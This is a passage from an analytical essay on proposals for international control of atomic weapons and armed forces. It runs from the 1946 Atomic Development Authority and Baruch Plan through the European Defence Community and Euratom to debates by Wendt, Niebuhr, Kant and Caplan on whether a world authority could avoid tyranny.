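The solution depends on uranium being the only material found in nature in useful quantities that can sustain a chain reaction, so whoever controls all the uranium controls the bomb. Thorium can also yield bomb material, but only with the help of uranium. The consultants admitted that the problem would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. Many of the technologies that worry Altmann, such as engineered pathogens and attack software, require no single scarce material that an authority could own.

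### What the Atomic Development Authority would have done

The Atomic Development Authority would have been a United Nations agency. It would have owned or leased every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, and run the mines, the refineries and the plants that made plutonium or enriched uranium. It alone could have done research on atomic explosives. With a licence, states and companies could have used radioactive materials in medicine and industry, and run research reactors and some power reactors on fuel leased from the Authority. The consultants estimated that about half of all atomic power would come from the Authority's own plants.

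To keep the licensed reactors safe, the Authority would have "denatured" their fuel by mixing in something to make it useless for bombs. Blending enriched uranium with ordinary uranium does keep it out of bombs until someone enriches it again, but denaturing plutonium proved not to work. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, therefore go too far in calling denaturing technically impossible, though they note that people believed in it at the time. The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move, and wanted the Authority to keep redrawing it. They asked how the Authority could take an activity back from a state after new discoveries had shown it to be dangerous, but did not answer.

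Most inspection would have happened in the course of other work. The Authority's geologists could have surveyed any region, and its engineers would have looked around the licensed reactors while advising the people who ran them. If the Authority suspected a laboratory it had no right to enter, it might have taken its evidence to the International Court, which could then have asked the government to let inspectors in. This is much weaker than a right to inspect any site at any time. The consultants thought it would be enough because a whole secret programme, from mine to bomb, would be too big to hide.

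The Authority would have had almost no means of defending itself. Barnard and colleagues thought that a United Nations guard at its plants could be little more than a token against the host country's army. They relied instead on a "strategic balance", spreading the plants and stockpiles among countries so that if one government seized the plants on its soil, others could seize the ones on theirs. The Authority would therefore have had a monopoly of dangerous materials but not of force, and if it failed, the world would have gone back to deterrence between states. Spreading the plants would also have given bomb-making equipment to countries that had none.

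The consultants did not propose a voting rule. They suggested that a United Nations body, perhaps the Security Council, could supervise the Authority much as congressional committees supervise American agencies, and they left the rest to negotiation.

The consultants were more definite about the order of steps. The Authority would first survey and take control of raw materials, then take over or build production plants, and deal with explosives last. The United States would hand over knowledge as each stage required it. Acheson's committee estimated that the earliest disclosures might shorten a capable rival's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year. The plan set no date by which the United States had to stop making bombs, and the consultants pointed out that if the plan collapsed halfway, the country would still be in a favourable position. This reassured the American government but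 gave the Soviet government reason to wonder whether the later stages would ever come.

### Baruch adds punishment

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier, to present an American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the Authority and most of its functions. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he left more of the mining and refining to private companies. His most important addition was a system of punishment, which the consultants had hardly discussed. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, named five offences:

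- having or using an atomic bomb illegally;
- having, or separating out, material suitable for one;
- seizing a plant that belonged to the Authority or worked under its licence;
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's activities;
- running a dangerous project without a licence or against its terms.

The plan called for penalties as immediate and certain as possible, and the United Nations could also try individuals, as the Allies were then doing at Nuremberg. But a permanent member of the Security Council could veto penalties against itself, so Baruch insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy. He argued that delay would be dangerous because, once the Authority had built plants around the world, a government that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

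He did not say who would carry out the punishment. The Authority had no army, so other states would have had to do it. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore think the quarrel over the veto had almost no strategic importance, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war, and states can go to war without the Security Council's permission. This is sound as a military judgement, but a war that the United Nations had lawfully ordered would have had a legitimacy that an American attack would not, and the Soviet government could expect to lose most votes.

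Baruch also fixed the order of the most important steps. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after a system of control was working and punishments were in place. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a "hidden U.S. veto" in this order, because the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium resources at the start, while the United States would have given up little and could still have abandoned the process. They present the order as one of Baruch's hawkish changes, but the consultants had also put raw materials first and left open when the United States would give up its bombs.

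### The Soviet counterproposal

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse order. States would first sign a convention never to use, make or store atomic weapons. They would destroy all existing bombs within three months of the convention taking effect. Breaking the convention would be a grave crime against humanity, and each state would have six months to pass laws with severe penalties for its own violators. One committee would organise the exchange of scientific information, and another would consider how to police the ban.

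| | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | The Authority | Each state |
| Inspection | From the start, by the Authority | A committee to consider methods |
| Who punishes a violator | The United Nations, without a veto | National courts, and the Security Council with its veto |
| When American bombs go | After control is working | Within three months |

Most of the Commission preferred the American version. Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico all spoke in favour of it on the day Gromyko presented his, according to a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946).

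In July Gromyko told a private meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only co-operation among nations could guarantee control, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. Two years later he said in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948) that inspection could supplement a ban, but that it made no sense to set up controls before deciding what they were for. He called the Authority the Americans proposed a kind of international trust that American monopolies would run as they liked. He answered the objection that states might break a ban without controls by saying that the same was true of every treaty.

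This last answer overlooks how much a state could gain by cheating on atomic disarmament. A state that secretly kept a few bombs after everyone else had destroyed theirs could have dictated terms, whereas one that cheats on a fishing treaty gains only some fish. Gromyko's complaint about American control was stronger, because the United States could count on a large majority in the Commission and the Security Council and would probably have had a similar one in an authority without a veto.

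### Why the talks failed

Soviet leaders privately saw that opposing inspection made them look bad. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, describes an October 1946 letter in which a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned that this weakened the Soviet position. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed offering permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, within the Security Council's system, and Stalin agreed. But the offer left the Soviet veto in place and did not give the Authority ownership of anything.

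The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals at the end of December 1946, with ten votes in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Talks continued with little purpose until May 1948, when the commissioners used their *Third Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1948) to declare an impasse. The next month the Soviet Union vetoed an American resolution on the subject, which had nine votes in favour and two against, from the Soviet Union and Soviet Ukraine (US Department of State, *501.BC Atomic/6–1148*).

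Each government had a military reason to reject the other's order of steps. OSTI's *international control* explains that American conventional forces were demobilising quickly and that Washington thought the bomb was holding back Soviet troops in Europe. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs within three months, before anybody could check what the Soviet Union was building. Under Baruch's order, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its programme while the United States still had bombs. The security dilemma applied to the order of disarmament as well as to the decision to disarm.

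A better timetable would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe write that the American administration had also lost hope by mid-1946 and negotiated mainly for propaganda. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. The episode is therefore good evidence that rivals who distrust each other will not create such an authority, but it doesn't show whether the Authority could have done its job.

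### The forces promised to the Security Council

Enforcing Baruch's punishments would have required soldiers, which the United Nations was supposed to have. All members agreed in Article 43 of its Charter, signed in June 1945, to make armed forces, assistance and facilities available to the Security Council when it called for them. Special agreements would set the number and type of troops each country provided, their readiness and their general locations. Members would also hold air force units ready for urgent action. A Military Staff Committee of the chiefs of staff of the five permanent members would direct the forces under the Council's authority.

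These would have been national troops on call. Each government would have recruited, paid and armed its own contingent and kept the rest of its forces. The Charter gave the Council no right to inspect any of these national forces. The Council then had eleven members, and using the contingents would have required seven votes, including those of all five permanent members.

In 1946 and 1947 the five chiefs of staff agreed on many general principles for the forces, but not on size, contributions or bases. The United States wanted about 20 divisions and several thousand aircraft, while the Soviet Union thought 12 divisions and a much smaller air force would be enough. The Soviet Union also wanted each permanent member to contribute the same strength and the same kinds of forces. The others preferred contributions of comparable value, so that one country could send ships and another infantry.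 Strict equality would have limited the American navy's contribution to what China could match.

The Soviet Union wanted the contingents to stay in their own countries until the Council needed them and to go home soon afterwards. The Western powers wanted to be able to station them elsewhere. The Soviet Union could veto any operation, so it had little to fear from the Council's orders. It had more reason to fear that the Western powers would use United Nations duty to justify basing aircraft near its borders.

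By the summer of 1948 the committee was deadlocked, and no country has ever concluded an Article 43 agreement. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, the Council could act because the Soviet delegate was boycotting it. But it had no troops of its own, so it could only recommend that members send help, which they did under American command. Today, governments voluntarily lend soldiers to the United Nations for particular peacekeeping missions and can withdraw them.

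### Clark and Sohn's world police

The American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn concluded that an authority strong enough to disarm states needed its own soldiers and a different way of voting. In *World Peace Through World Law*, first published in 1958, they rewrote the UN Charter article by article. Under their plan, every country would disband its military forces and keep only lightly armed police, with at most two officers per 1,000 inhabitants and no more than 500,000 in total.

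A United Nations Peace Force would replace the armies. It would have 200,000 to 600,000 full-time professionals and a reserve of another 600,000 to 1,200,000 partly trained people. All would be individual volunteers, recruited mainly from smaller countries, and no nation's citizens could make up more than 3 per cent of either the standing force or the reserve. Because the force would need members from at least 34 countries, no government could cripple it by calling its own citizens home, whereas any government could have withdrawn its Article 43 contingent.

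The Peace Force would first take over weapons that the disbanding armies no longer needed, and a United Nations agency would later supply new ones. The Force could never have biological or chemical weapons and would not normally have nuclear weapons. A separate United Nations body would keep some nuclear weapons in reserve, and the General Assembly could release them only if a state had used a nuclear weapon or was about to.

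Police in the four largest countries together would still have outnumbered the world authority's standing force of at most 600,000. Based on populations around 1960, China and India could each have had the maximum of 500,000 police, the Soviet Union about 420,000 and the United States about 360,000, for a total of nearly 1.8 million. The authority's superiority would have depended on its heavy weapons and on inspectors making sure that nobody else had any.

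Clark and Sohn proposed replacing the Security Council with an Executive Council of 17 members, elected by the General Assembly. Important decisions would need 12 votes, and no member would have a veto. Seats in the Assembly would depend roughly on population, with 30 for each of the four largest countries and as few as one for the smallest. After two years of preparation, including a census of weapons, every country would cut its forces by about a tenth of the original total each year for ten years. Inspectors would check each cut before the next one began. To search a place outside their normal rights of access, they would need permission from a United Nations court, an arrangement close to the one the consultants had suggested in 1946.

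Clark and Sohn's plan is the most complete of these, and comes nearest to a monopoly of legitimate violence in Weber's sense. Its weakness is the transition. In the fifth year states would still have about half their armies while the Peace Force was only partly built, and a great power could stop the process by refusing the next cut. A rule could forbid this, but for several years nobody would be strong enough to enforce it.

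### The American programme of 1961

Three years later some of these ideas appeared in official American policy. In September 1961 the State Department published *Freedom from War*, a programme for "general and complete disarmament" that President Kennedy presented to the United Nations the same month. In the first of its three stages, the United States and the Soviet Union would each reduce their armed forces to 2.1 million people, stop producing material for nuclear weapons and begin cutting the missiles and bombers that carried them. A new International Disarmament Organization within the United Nations would verify the cuts.

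In the second stage, states would make deeper cuts and set up a permanent United Nations Peace Force. In the third, they would keep disarming until no state had the military power to challenge that force. Each country would keep only the non-nuclear forces it needed for internal order and for its contribution to the Peace Force.

The programme's final stage resembled Clark and Sohn's, but the programme was much less exact about how to reach it. It did not settle who would command the Peace Force or whether a permanent member could veto its use. If the veto remained, the permanent members would have disarmed in favour of an army that could never act against any of them. But the Soviet Union had refused in 1946 to accept enforcement without a veto. The programme also gave the American government an answer to Nikita Khrushchev, who had called for complete disarmament at the United Nations in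 1959. It is doubtful that either government took the last stage very seriously, though both had to say publicly what they would accept in the earlier stages.

### May inspectors count what a state keeps?

Earlier that year the two governments had begun talks on the principles for such a treaty. John McCloy, who had sat on Acheson's committee in 1946, negotiated for the United States, and Valerian Zorin, a deputy foreign minister, for the Soviet Union. On 20 September 1961 they published a joint statement that called for complete disarmament in stages, a United Nations peace force, and inspectors with unrestricted access, without veto, to all places as necessary for effective verification.

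McCloy and Zorin could not agree on what the inspectors should verify. McCloy wanted the statement to say that inspectors would check both the weapons a state gave up and the forces it kept, to ensure that those forces never exceeded the agreed level. Zorin refused, saying that the Soviet Union accepted control over disarmament but that control over the remaining armaments would be legalised espionage. To save the statement, McCloy took the sentence out and put the American position in a separate letter.

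Suppose a state declares 600 missiles and promises to destroy 300. Under Zorin's rule, inspectors watch 300 missiles being destroyed and then leave. The state has 300 left if its declaration was honest and 700 left if it really had 1,000, but the inspectors see the same thing in both cases. McCloy was right that verifying the destruction does not show whether the declared number was true.

But to check how many missiles remained, inspectors would have to visit the bases of the other 300 and search elsewhere for undeclared ones. This transparency-security trade-off is most severe early in disarmament, when the other side still has hundreds of missiles. In 1961 the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than many Americans had feared, and its security depended partly on American uncertainty about the number, so Zorin's objection was not simply an excuse.

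To reduce the problem, Sohn suggested that each country divide its territory into zones and declare how many weapons were in each. The other side would then choose one zone at a time for a thorough search, and the area open to inspectors would grow as the number of weapons fell. With ten zones, a state that hid missiles in one would run a 10 per cent risk of discovery in the first round, 30 per cent by the third and 100 per cent by the last. The United States included zonal inspection in its 1962 disarmament proposals. The Soviet Union did not accept it, and the talks on complete disarmament failed, although governments later agreed on more limited treaties.

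### Cheneval's authority over stored warheads

The philosopher Francis Cheneval, of the University of Zurich, returns to the narrower idea of 1946, an authority over one kind of weapon. In *Nuclear Weapons Under Supranational Authority* (2024), he rejects both world government and the complete abolition of nuclear weapons. Under his plan, states would hand over to the authority all their warheads, weapons-grade uranium enrichment and nuclear weapons research. The authority would keep the warheads disarmed in storage and could arm one only for tests in outer space. An independent body would oversee everything it did.

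His case for change begins with probability. If each crisis or false alarm has a chance *p* of leading to nuclear war, the chance of surviving *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an invented *p* of 1 per cent, the chance of surviving 100 such events would be about 37 per cent. Cheneval recalls the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false. Someone in Petrov's place may one day judge wrongly, and each additional nuclear state creates more occasions for such a mistake. The formula assumes that *p* stays the same, but governments can lower *p* by learning from near misses. The argument therefore supports reducing the risk in general more than it supports this particular remedy.

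He would keep the warheads because knowledge of how to build them will not disappear, and because humanity might need one against an asteroid. His case depends heavily on the asteroid threat, since he concedes that his authority would be unnecessary if every state joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons. In 2022 NASA changed an asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it, so a nuclear explosive may be necessary only for a very large asteroid or one discovered late. The tests he allows in space would also break the 1963 test-ban treaty as it stands.

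Cheneval takes seriously the objection that large conventional wars might return. The political scientist Joseph Nye compared nuclear weapons to a crystal ball that shows leaders the destruction a war would bring, which the leaders of 1914 could not see. States that gave away their warheads might lose the restraint that comes from this foresight. Cheneval replies that states able to agree on such a transfer would already have a more civilised relationship. If so, better relations would account for much of the benefit he credits to the authority. He answers the worry that the authority might abuse its monopoly by saying that it would have limited powers, no armed warheads ready for use, and oversight from other institutions.

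Cheneval proposes no voting rule, no timetable and no force to guard the weapons stores. His model is the European Coal and Steel Community of 1951, in which France, West Germany and four other countries put their coal and steel industries, which they would need for a war, under a common authority. A steel industry large enough to sustain a long war is too large to hide, but a nuclear power that secretly kept ten warheads would have a usable arsenal while the authority was still building its own. Cheneval does not explain how inspectors would find those warheads.

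## Could states hand over their armed forces step by step?

Once a world authority had disarmed every state, military secrecy would lose its main purpose and inspection would become ordinary police work. Until then, each state has to open its bases to rivals that still have armies. Governments will not disarm until inspectors can search everywhere for hidden weapons, but they will not allow such searches while their rivals are armed. The plans of 1946 and 1961 both left this transition problem unsolved.

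### What a hidden reserve is worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that states A and B each have 1,000 missiles. They cut to 600 in stage 1, to 100 in stage 2 and to none in stage 3, when a world authority takes over with 400 missiles of its own. Inspectors have visited every declared base, so each side knows where the other's declared missiles are. A missile fired at an enemy missile on the ground destroys it four times out of five. B has secretly kept 100 extra missiles, which it holds back while attacking with all its declared ones.

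| | Declared missiles on each side | A's missiles left after B's attack | B's hidden missiles | Authority's missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before disarmament | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| After stage 1 | 600 | 120 | 100 | 0 |
| After stage 2 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| After stage 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 400 |

Before disarmament, the reserve gives B little advantage, because A could answer the attack with twice as many missiles as B has left. A is still slightly ahead after stage 1. After stage 2, B has five times as many missiles as A and could dictate terms. After stage 3, the reserve again gives B little advantage, because the authority has four times as many missiles as the reserve. But if the authority had only 50 missiles ready by then, B would be the strongest power in the world. The risk is therefore greatest between the end of stage 2 and the day the authority becomes stronger than any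 reserve a state could plausibly hide.

Inspection can ease this problem by finding B's reserve, but it can also worsen it by showing B where A's missiles are. Without that information, B would still have twice as many missiles as A after stage 2, but it could not disarm A. A therefore has the most reason to hide its last 100 missiles when it most needs inspectors to find B's reserve.

The authority could have its 400 missiles ready by the end of stage 2. Each state would then have to accept a force stronger than its own that a rival might still gain control of. Alternatively, the two states could stop at 600 missiles each until the authority was ready, but either could then defy an authority with only 400.

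### The planned European army

Western Europe came closest to merging national armies by treaty. In 1950 the French prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a European army, mainly so that West Germany could rearm without its own army. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty for a European Defence Community in May 1952.

Article 1 of the *European Defense Community Treaty* (1952), in the translation that the U.S. Senate printed, made the Community "supranational in character", with common institutions, armed forces and budget. Under Article 9, "No member State shall recruit or maintain national armed forces". But states could keep troops for overseas territories and for missions in Berlin, in Austria or under the United Nations, some warships, and a bodyguard for the head of state. Police forces also stayed national.

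The Community's rules on weapons were closer to the way a state regulates a chemical plant than those of any arms control treaty. A Commissariat of nine people, with no more than two from any country, would have run the Community without taking instructions from governments. Article 107 banned the production of weapons, including atomic ones, as well as building prototypes and even technical research on weapons, unless the Commissariat gave a licence. A firm that produced arms without a licence risked a fine of up to 50 times their value. The Commissariat could send agents to check arms firms and ask to join governments' own checks. A government that thought a request for information unnecessary had ten days to go to the Community's court, and could withhold the information until the court ruled.

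The Community also had a partial answer to the transition problem. Soldiers would have changed commanders without disbanding, so no country would have been defenceless during the handover. In wartime NATO's supreme commander would have led them, and American troops were already in Europe. The soldiers would have worn a common uniform and served in multinational army corps, according to ALCIDE's *The European Defense Community (EDC)*, a page from a project that wants to revive the plan.

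However, all the soldiers in a basic unit would have come from one country, and an infantry unit had up to 13,000 soldiers in peacetime. A government could also ask for some of its troops back to deal with unrest at home or an emergency overseas. A member that turned against the Community would therefore have found much of its old army intact, though under foreign generals.

West Germany and the three smaller countries ratified the treaty, but France, which had proposed the supranational army as a way of controlling German soldiers, did not. On 30 August 1954 the French National Assembly voted 319 to 264 for a procedural motion that ended the debate and defeated the treaty. Gaullists opposed giving up the national army, Communists opposed rearming Germany against the Soviet Union, and many deputies remembered the German occupation. Wikipedia's *Treaty establishing the European Defence Community*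 adds that the French government had worried about losing sovereignty since the negotiations.

ALCIDE (2025), whose members include legal scholars and historians, argues that the treaty could still enter into force. Article 132 requires every signatory to ratify it first, and only France and Italy have not done so.

The defeat is discouraging because conditions were so good. The six countries feared the same enemy, the United States protected them, and none of them had nuclear weapons. A world authority would have no outside enemy to unite its members and no outside protector to reassure them. But a close vote in one parliament does not prove that such mergers are impossible, and none of the other five countries rejected this one.

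### Inspectors who never saw a French warhead

Less than two months after the vote, the six countries and Britain agreed on a looser arrangement, Western European Union (WEU), in which each kept its own army. The amended treaty, reproduced in IALANA's *Vertrag der WEU* (2015), required the WEU Council to "establish immediately an Agency for the Control of Armaments". The Council would decide questions from the agency by simple majority, so no government had a veto. The protocol on forces, published by CVCE (2003), adopted the failed Community's ceilings for the peacetime forces that France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands assigned to NATO on the European mainland.

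The agency had about 20 experts, according to the historian Jenny Raflik's *Arms control*. Governments answered a yearly questionnaire about their weapons, and teams of three experts checked the answers at barracks, depots and factories. The agency warned governments of its inspection programme in advance, but its rules, in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (1960), let the director tell national authorities not to warn the firm concerned. Access to privately owned arms factories needed a separate convention, which was still waiting for ratifications in 1962, according to *Western European Union Armaments Control* in Hansard, the record of the British parliament.

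Raflik credits the agency with restoring trust between France and Germany. France had feared that West Germany would build too large an army, but the Germans took until the end of 1963 to raise the 12 planned divisions. The more serious quarrels were between France and Britain. Britain had kept its own territory outside the agency's authority, and it restricted visits to its depots in mainland Europe by calling them NATO facilities.

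West Germany had promised not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, but France had not, and it tested an atomic bomb in 1960. Under the treaty, the Council was to fix the size of the French stock and controls were to begin at the same time, but only once certain conditions had been met. In February 1962 a British minister, Edward Heath, told parliament that these conditions had not been met (Hansard, 21 February 1962). In March he said that the agency had therefore appointed no nuclear weapons specialists (Hansard, 5 March 1962).

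That November Heath explained that controls would begin only after the government concerned gave notice that "effective production" was taking place. France could postpone inspection by not sending the notice. Philip Noel-Baker, a Labour politician who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work on disarmament, asked whether the West had not always told the Russians that such a system was unsatisfactory (Hansard, 12 November 1962). The next spring Heath reported that the agency had found the governments' statements for 1962 satisfactory (Hansard, 20 March 1963). In December 1968 the agency still applied no controls to atomic weapons (Hansard, 20 December 1968).

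France complained, fairly, of unequal treatment. In a 1961 exchange that CVCE summarises, it pointed out that WEU had no control over American atomic weapons on the continent and that the Council would be limiting France alone. It also held that deterrence was purely a matter of national sovereignty. Britain also refused to put its nuclear force under joint control, CVCE notes, because it would have had no guarantee of a quick decision to use it.

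The transparency-security trade-off explains only part of this. Inspectors from Belgium or Italy might have leaked secrets to Moscow, but neither country was going to attack France. French leaders wanted independence and equal status with Britain and the United States, and better ways of protecting secrets would not have satisfied them. A world authority would encounter the same desire for independence and status in every nuclear power, even if nobody feared its inspectors.

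### Euratom's exemption for defence

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, began work in 1958 with the same six members. On paper it resembles the authority that the American consultants had designed in 1946. Article 86 of its 1957 treaty makes "special fissile materials", mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, "the property of the Community." Article 81 gives inspectors access "at all times" to the places, data and people that deal with material subject to inspection. If an operator turns them away, the European Commission can ask the European Court of Justice for an order.

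The Community's ownership is limited, because Article 87 gives states and companies an unlimited right to use material they have properly acquired. Under Article 84, inspection "may not extend to materials intended to meet defence requirements" while a state is processing them for that purpose or after it has put them in a military establishment. The Community owns only material that is subject to inspection, so it does not own the plutonium in a French warhead. In 2005 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a British naval reactor, that the treaty does not apply to military uses at all.

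This exemption made Euratom acceptable to France, which was preparing to build a bomb, because European inspectors could enter its civilian plants but not its weapons programme. Euratom is good evidence that states will accept supranational inspection, and even ownership, of a dual-use technology, but it is no evidence that they will accept either for their weapons. If France did disarm one day, however, experienced inspectors would be ready to take charge of the material, which no state could have counted on in 1946.

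### Wendt's inevitable world state

European governments tried to create common control by treaty. Alexander Wendt, whom *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) describes as perhaps America's most influential theorist of international relations, expects a world monopoly to emerge whether or not anyone plans it. Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, guesses that this will take less than a hundred years, though his argument does not depend on the date. He describes five stages:

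1. States treat one another as enemies without rights.
2. They recognise each other's sovereignty but still fight limited wars.
3. They settle disputes peacefully, but nobody has to help a victim of attack.
4. They defend one another voluntarily.
5. They give up the right to decide alone on organised violence, and a common authority can enforce its decisions.

Two forces drive the process. The first is that people and groups want others to recognise them as equals and will risk their lives for it, so any order that denies them recognition is unstable. The second is that military technology makes war more and more destructive. Wendt takes this idea from the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who argues that the useful size of a state depends on the weapons of the time. Artillery helped kings defeat feudal lords and build larger states. Nuclear missiles can destroy even a large state in a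 single attack, so security may now require an organisation that covers the whole world.

Wendt compares the process to a kitten growing into a cat. The kitten's structure rules out any other outcome unless it falls ill or dies, so it needs neither an intention to become a cat nor a pull from the future. He thinks states may likewise slip back a stage, but the tensions in each earlier stage will push them forward again. For example, a voluntary defence arrangement is unstable because a member can leave and rearm.

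This account offers a way around the transition problem. By the fourth stage states no longer expect to attack one another, so a hidden reserve of 100 missiles would frighten them much less. France and Germany have reached this point, and neither now fears the other's army. Wendt would also let states keep their national armies, instead of requiring a single United Nations army, if a common body could give them binding orders. In 2003 he thought the European Union was "already not far from" meeting his conditions regionally. That was too generous, since the Union still cannot order a member's army into battle.

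Wendt's historical evidence is an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC and has fewer than 200 states today. The number therefore halved roughly every 260 years. At that rate, going from 200 states to one would take another 2,000 years, so his much earlier date rests on his claims about technology and recognition. The number of states also rose in the twentieth century as empires broke up, which he regards as a step towards a union of equals.

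Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that human choices leave the outcome open. Wendt belongs to the constructivist school, which holds that states' ideas about one another shape world politics, and those ideas can change in either direction. The objection is strong, because if every setback counts as temporary and the theory sets no deadline, it is hard to say what would refute it. Even if Wendt is right about the outcome, his theory does not explain how a government can survive until then, possibly through the arms races Altmann fears.

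### Pooling, conquest and catastrophe

Governments could also pool their powers gradually, without a fixed end in view. Jachtenfuchs distinguishes control over soldiers and police, which states have kept, from ideas about when force is legitimate, which international institutions increasingly shape. European states have pooled some of their authority to decide when force is legitimate, but almost none of their control over soldiers and police. Gradual pooling avoids a sudden transfer of power, but it may stop wherever members want it to, as it did in the Western European Union when it came to French warheads.

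The sociologist Martin Shaw thinks more has already changed than this suggests. In a 2000 book, he described a conglomerate of Western states led by the United States. In *Global State Formation in the 21st Century*, Shaw (2015) recalls that he saw the conglomerate and the international institutions it largely dominates as the beginning of a global state, though a highly contradictory one. But Russia and China are outside the conglomerate, and any limit on the most dangerous weapons would have to include them.

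One power could instead impose a monopoly by force. This would avoid the dangerous middle stage, since that power could keep its own army while disarming everyone else, as the Allies disarmed Germany in 1945. But trying this on a nuclear power could cause the war that the authority was supposed to prevent. A conqueror that denied its subjects equal standing would also lack the legitimacy that Weber's definition requires, and Wendt expects that it would eventually face revolts.

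A catastrophe might persuade governments to agree to what they now refuse. Wendt suggests that the memory of a regional nuclear war could push states towards union, as the memory of two world wars helped to unite Europe. The Second World War did lead to the United Nations and the European Coal and Steel Community, but the talks on the Baruch Plan failed even though they began less than a year after Hiroshima. Much would probably depend on whom the survivors blamed. An accidental war might make common control attractive, but a deliberate attack could leave governments more determined to keep their own weapons.

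### Can a government create the community it needs?

The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, who died in 1971, doubted that signing a constitution could create a world government. In *World Community and World Government* (republished in 2021), he wrote that "governments presuppose community and in turn perfect it; but they cannot create it." People obey a court that rules against them partly because they already feel they belong to the same society as their opponents. Without that feeling, a new government has to rely on force, and its own soldiers may take sides.

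Fagley's *World Government vs. World Community* (republished in 2021) made a related complaint about campaigners who wanted to turn the young United Nations quickly into a world government as the answer to the atomic bomb. He quoted Alexander Hamilton, one of the founders of the United States, who described the American constitution as a compromise among "dissimilar interests and inclinations". That compromise had been hard to reach even among thirteen neighbouring states.

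Niebuhr still wanted states to extend the small basis for community that they already had. Sabella explains in *The Peril and Promise of World Community* that Niebuhr considered attempts to build a world community all but inevitable, and thought the alternative to taking the risk was a cycle of catastrophic wars.

A defender of a world authority can start from Niebuhr's concession that governments perfect community. If so, a modest institution can build enough trust to make a stronger one possible. WEU's agency is a small example, since its inspections, along with NATO and a common enemy, helped the French to stop fearing German rearmament.

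States have also helped to create nations. When Italy united in 1861, most of its people did not speak Italian, and schools and military service later made them more alike. But armies had united much of the country by force. Italy is therefore better evidence that people can become a community after they share a government than that independent states will accept a common government before their people are a community.

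Wendt replies that mutual recognition itself creates a sense of "we", and that a world state could leave culture, the economy and local politics to its members. An authority that dealt only with weapons would need less common feeling than one that also taxed people and ran schools. This reply to Niebuhr is most useful for the inspectorate and the storage sites, which could work with competent staff and fair rules, as Euratom's do. It is much less convincing for the armed force, because soldiers ordered to act against a great power would have to regard the order as legitimate even when it meant disarming their own country.

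## Could an armed world authority be kept under democratic control?

Whoever commands an army strong enough to disarm any country could also use it to rule every country. Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, and some of the people it persecuted had escaped abroad. Under a tyrannical world authority, there would be no foreign army to intervene and no other country to flee to.

### Kant and Caplan on a tyranny without neighbours

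Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, wanted lasting peace, but in *Perpetual Peace* he preferred separate states, even at the risk of war, to a "universal monarchy". He wrote that laws lose their force as a government's range expands, and that the result is a "soulless despotism" which destroys "the seed of good" and eventually collapses into anarchy. He hoped for a peace that rested on balance and vigorous competition between peoples, not one "on the graveyard of freedom".

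The philosopher Bo Fang, in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, finds two reasons for this fear. Kant relied on public criticism to restrain rulers, but people lose interest in decisions taken far away that seldom seem to affect them. He also thought that rivalry restrains rulers, because a state needs wealth to keep up with its neighbours and cannot become wealthy without leaving its people some freedom. A world ruler would have no neighbours, and so would lack this reason to leave people free.

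Scholars disagree about how broadly Kant's warning applies. Pauline Kleingeld reads it as an objection only to uniting the world by violence, and Kant does write of one power overgrowing the rest. Fang replies that Kant knew most states had begun in violence and did not call them despotic for that reason. If Kleingeld is right, Kant's objection would not apply to an authority that states created by treaty, though its distance from citizens and lack of rivals would still be problems.

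The American economist Bryan Caplan makes a similar argument from twentieth-century history, in a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He thinks totalitarian governments were good at crushing opposition but bad at choosing successors. After Stalin died, Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, and after Mao died, Deng Xiaoping moved China towards free markets. Caplan believes such governments softened mainly because their officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could hide this by closing its borders, but it would then fall behind countries that learned from one another. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because there would be no other countries to compare it with or for it to fall behind.

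Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. He raises his estimate to 25 per cent if the number of countries falls to one, and lowers it to 0.1 per cent if the number does not fall. He admits that this involves guesswork, and he counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one. Caplan answered that any world government would begin democratically, and that he worried about what it might become.

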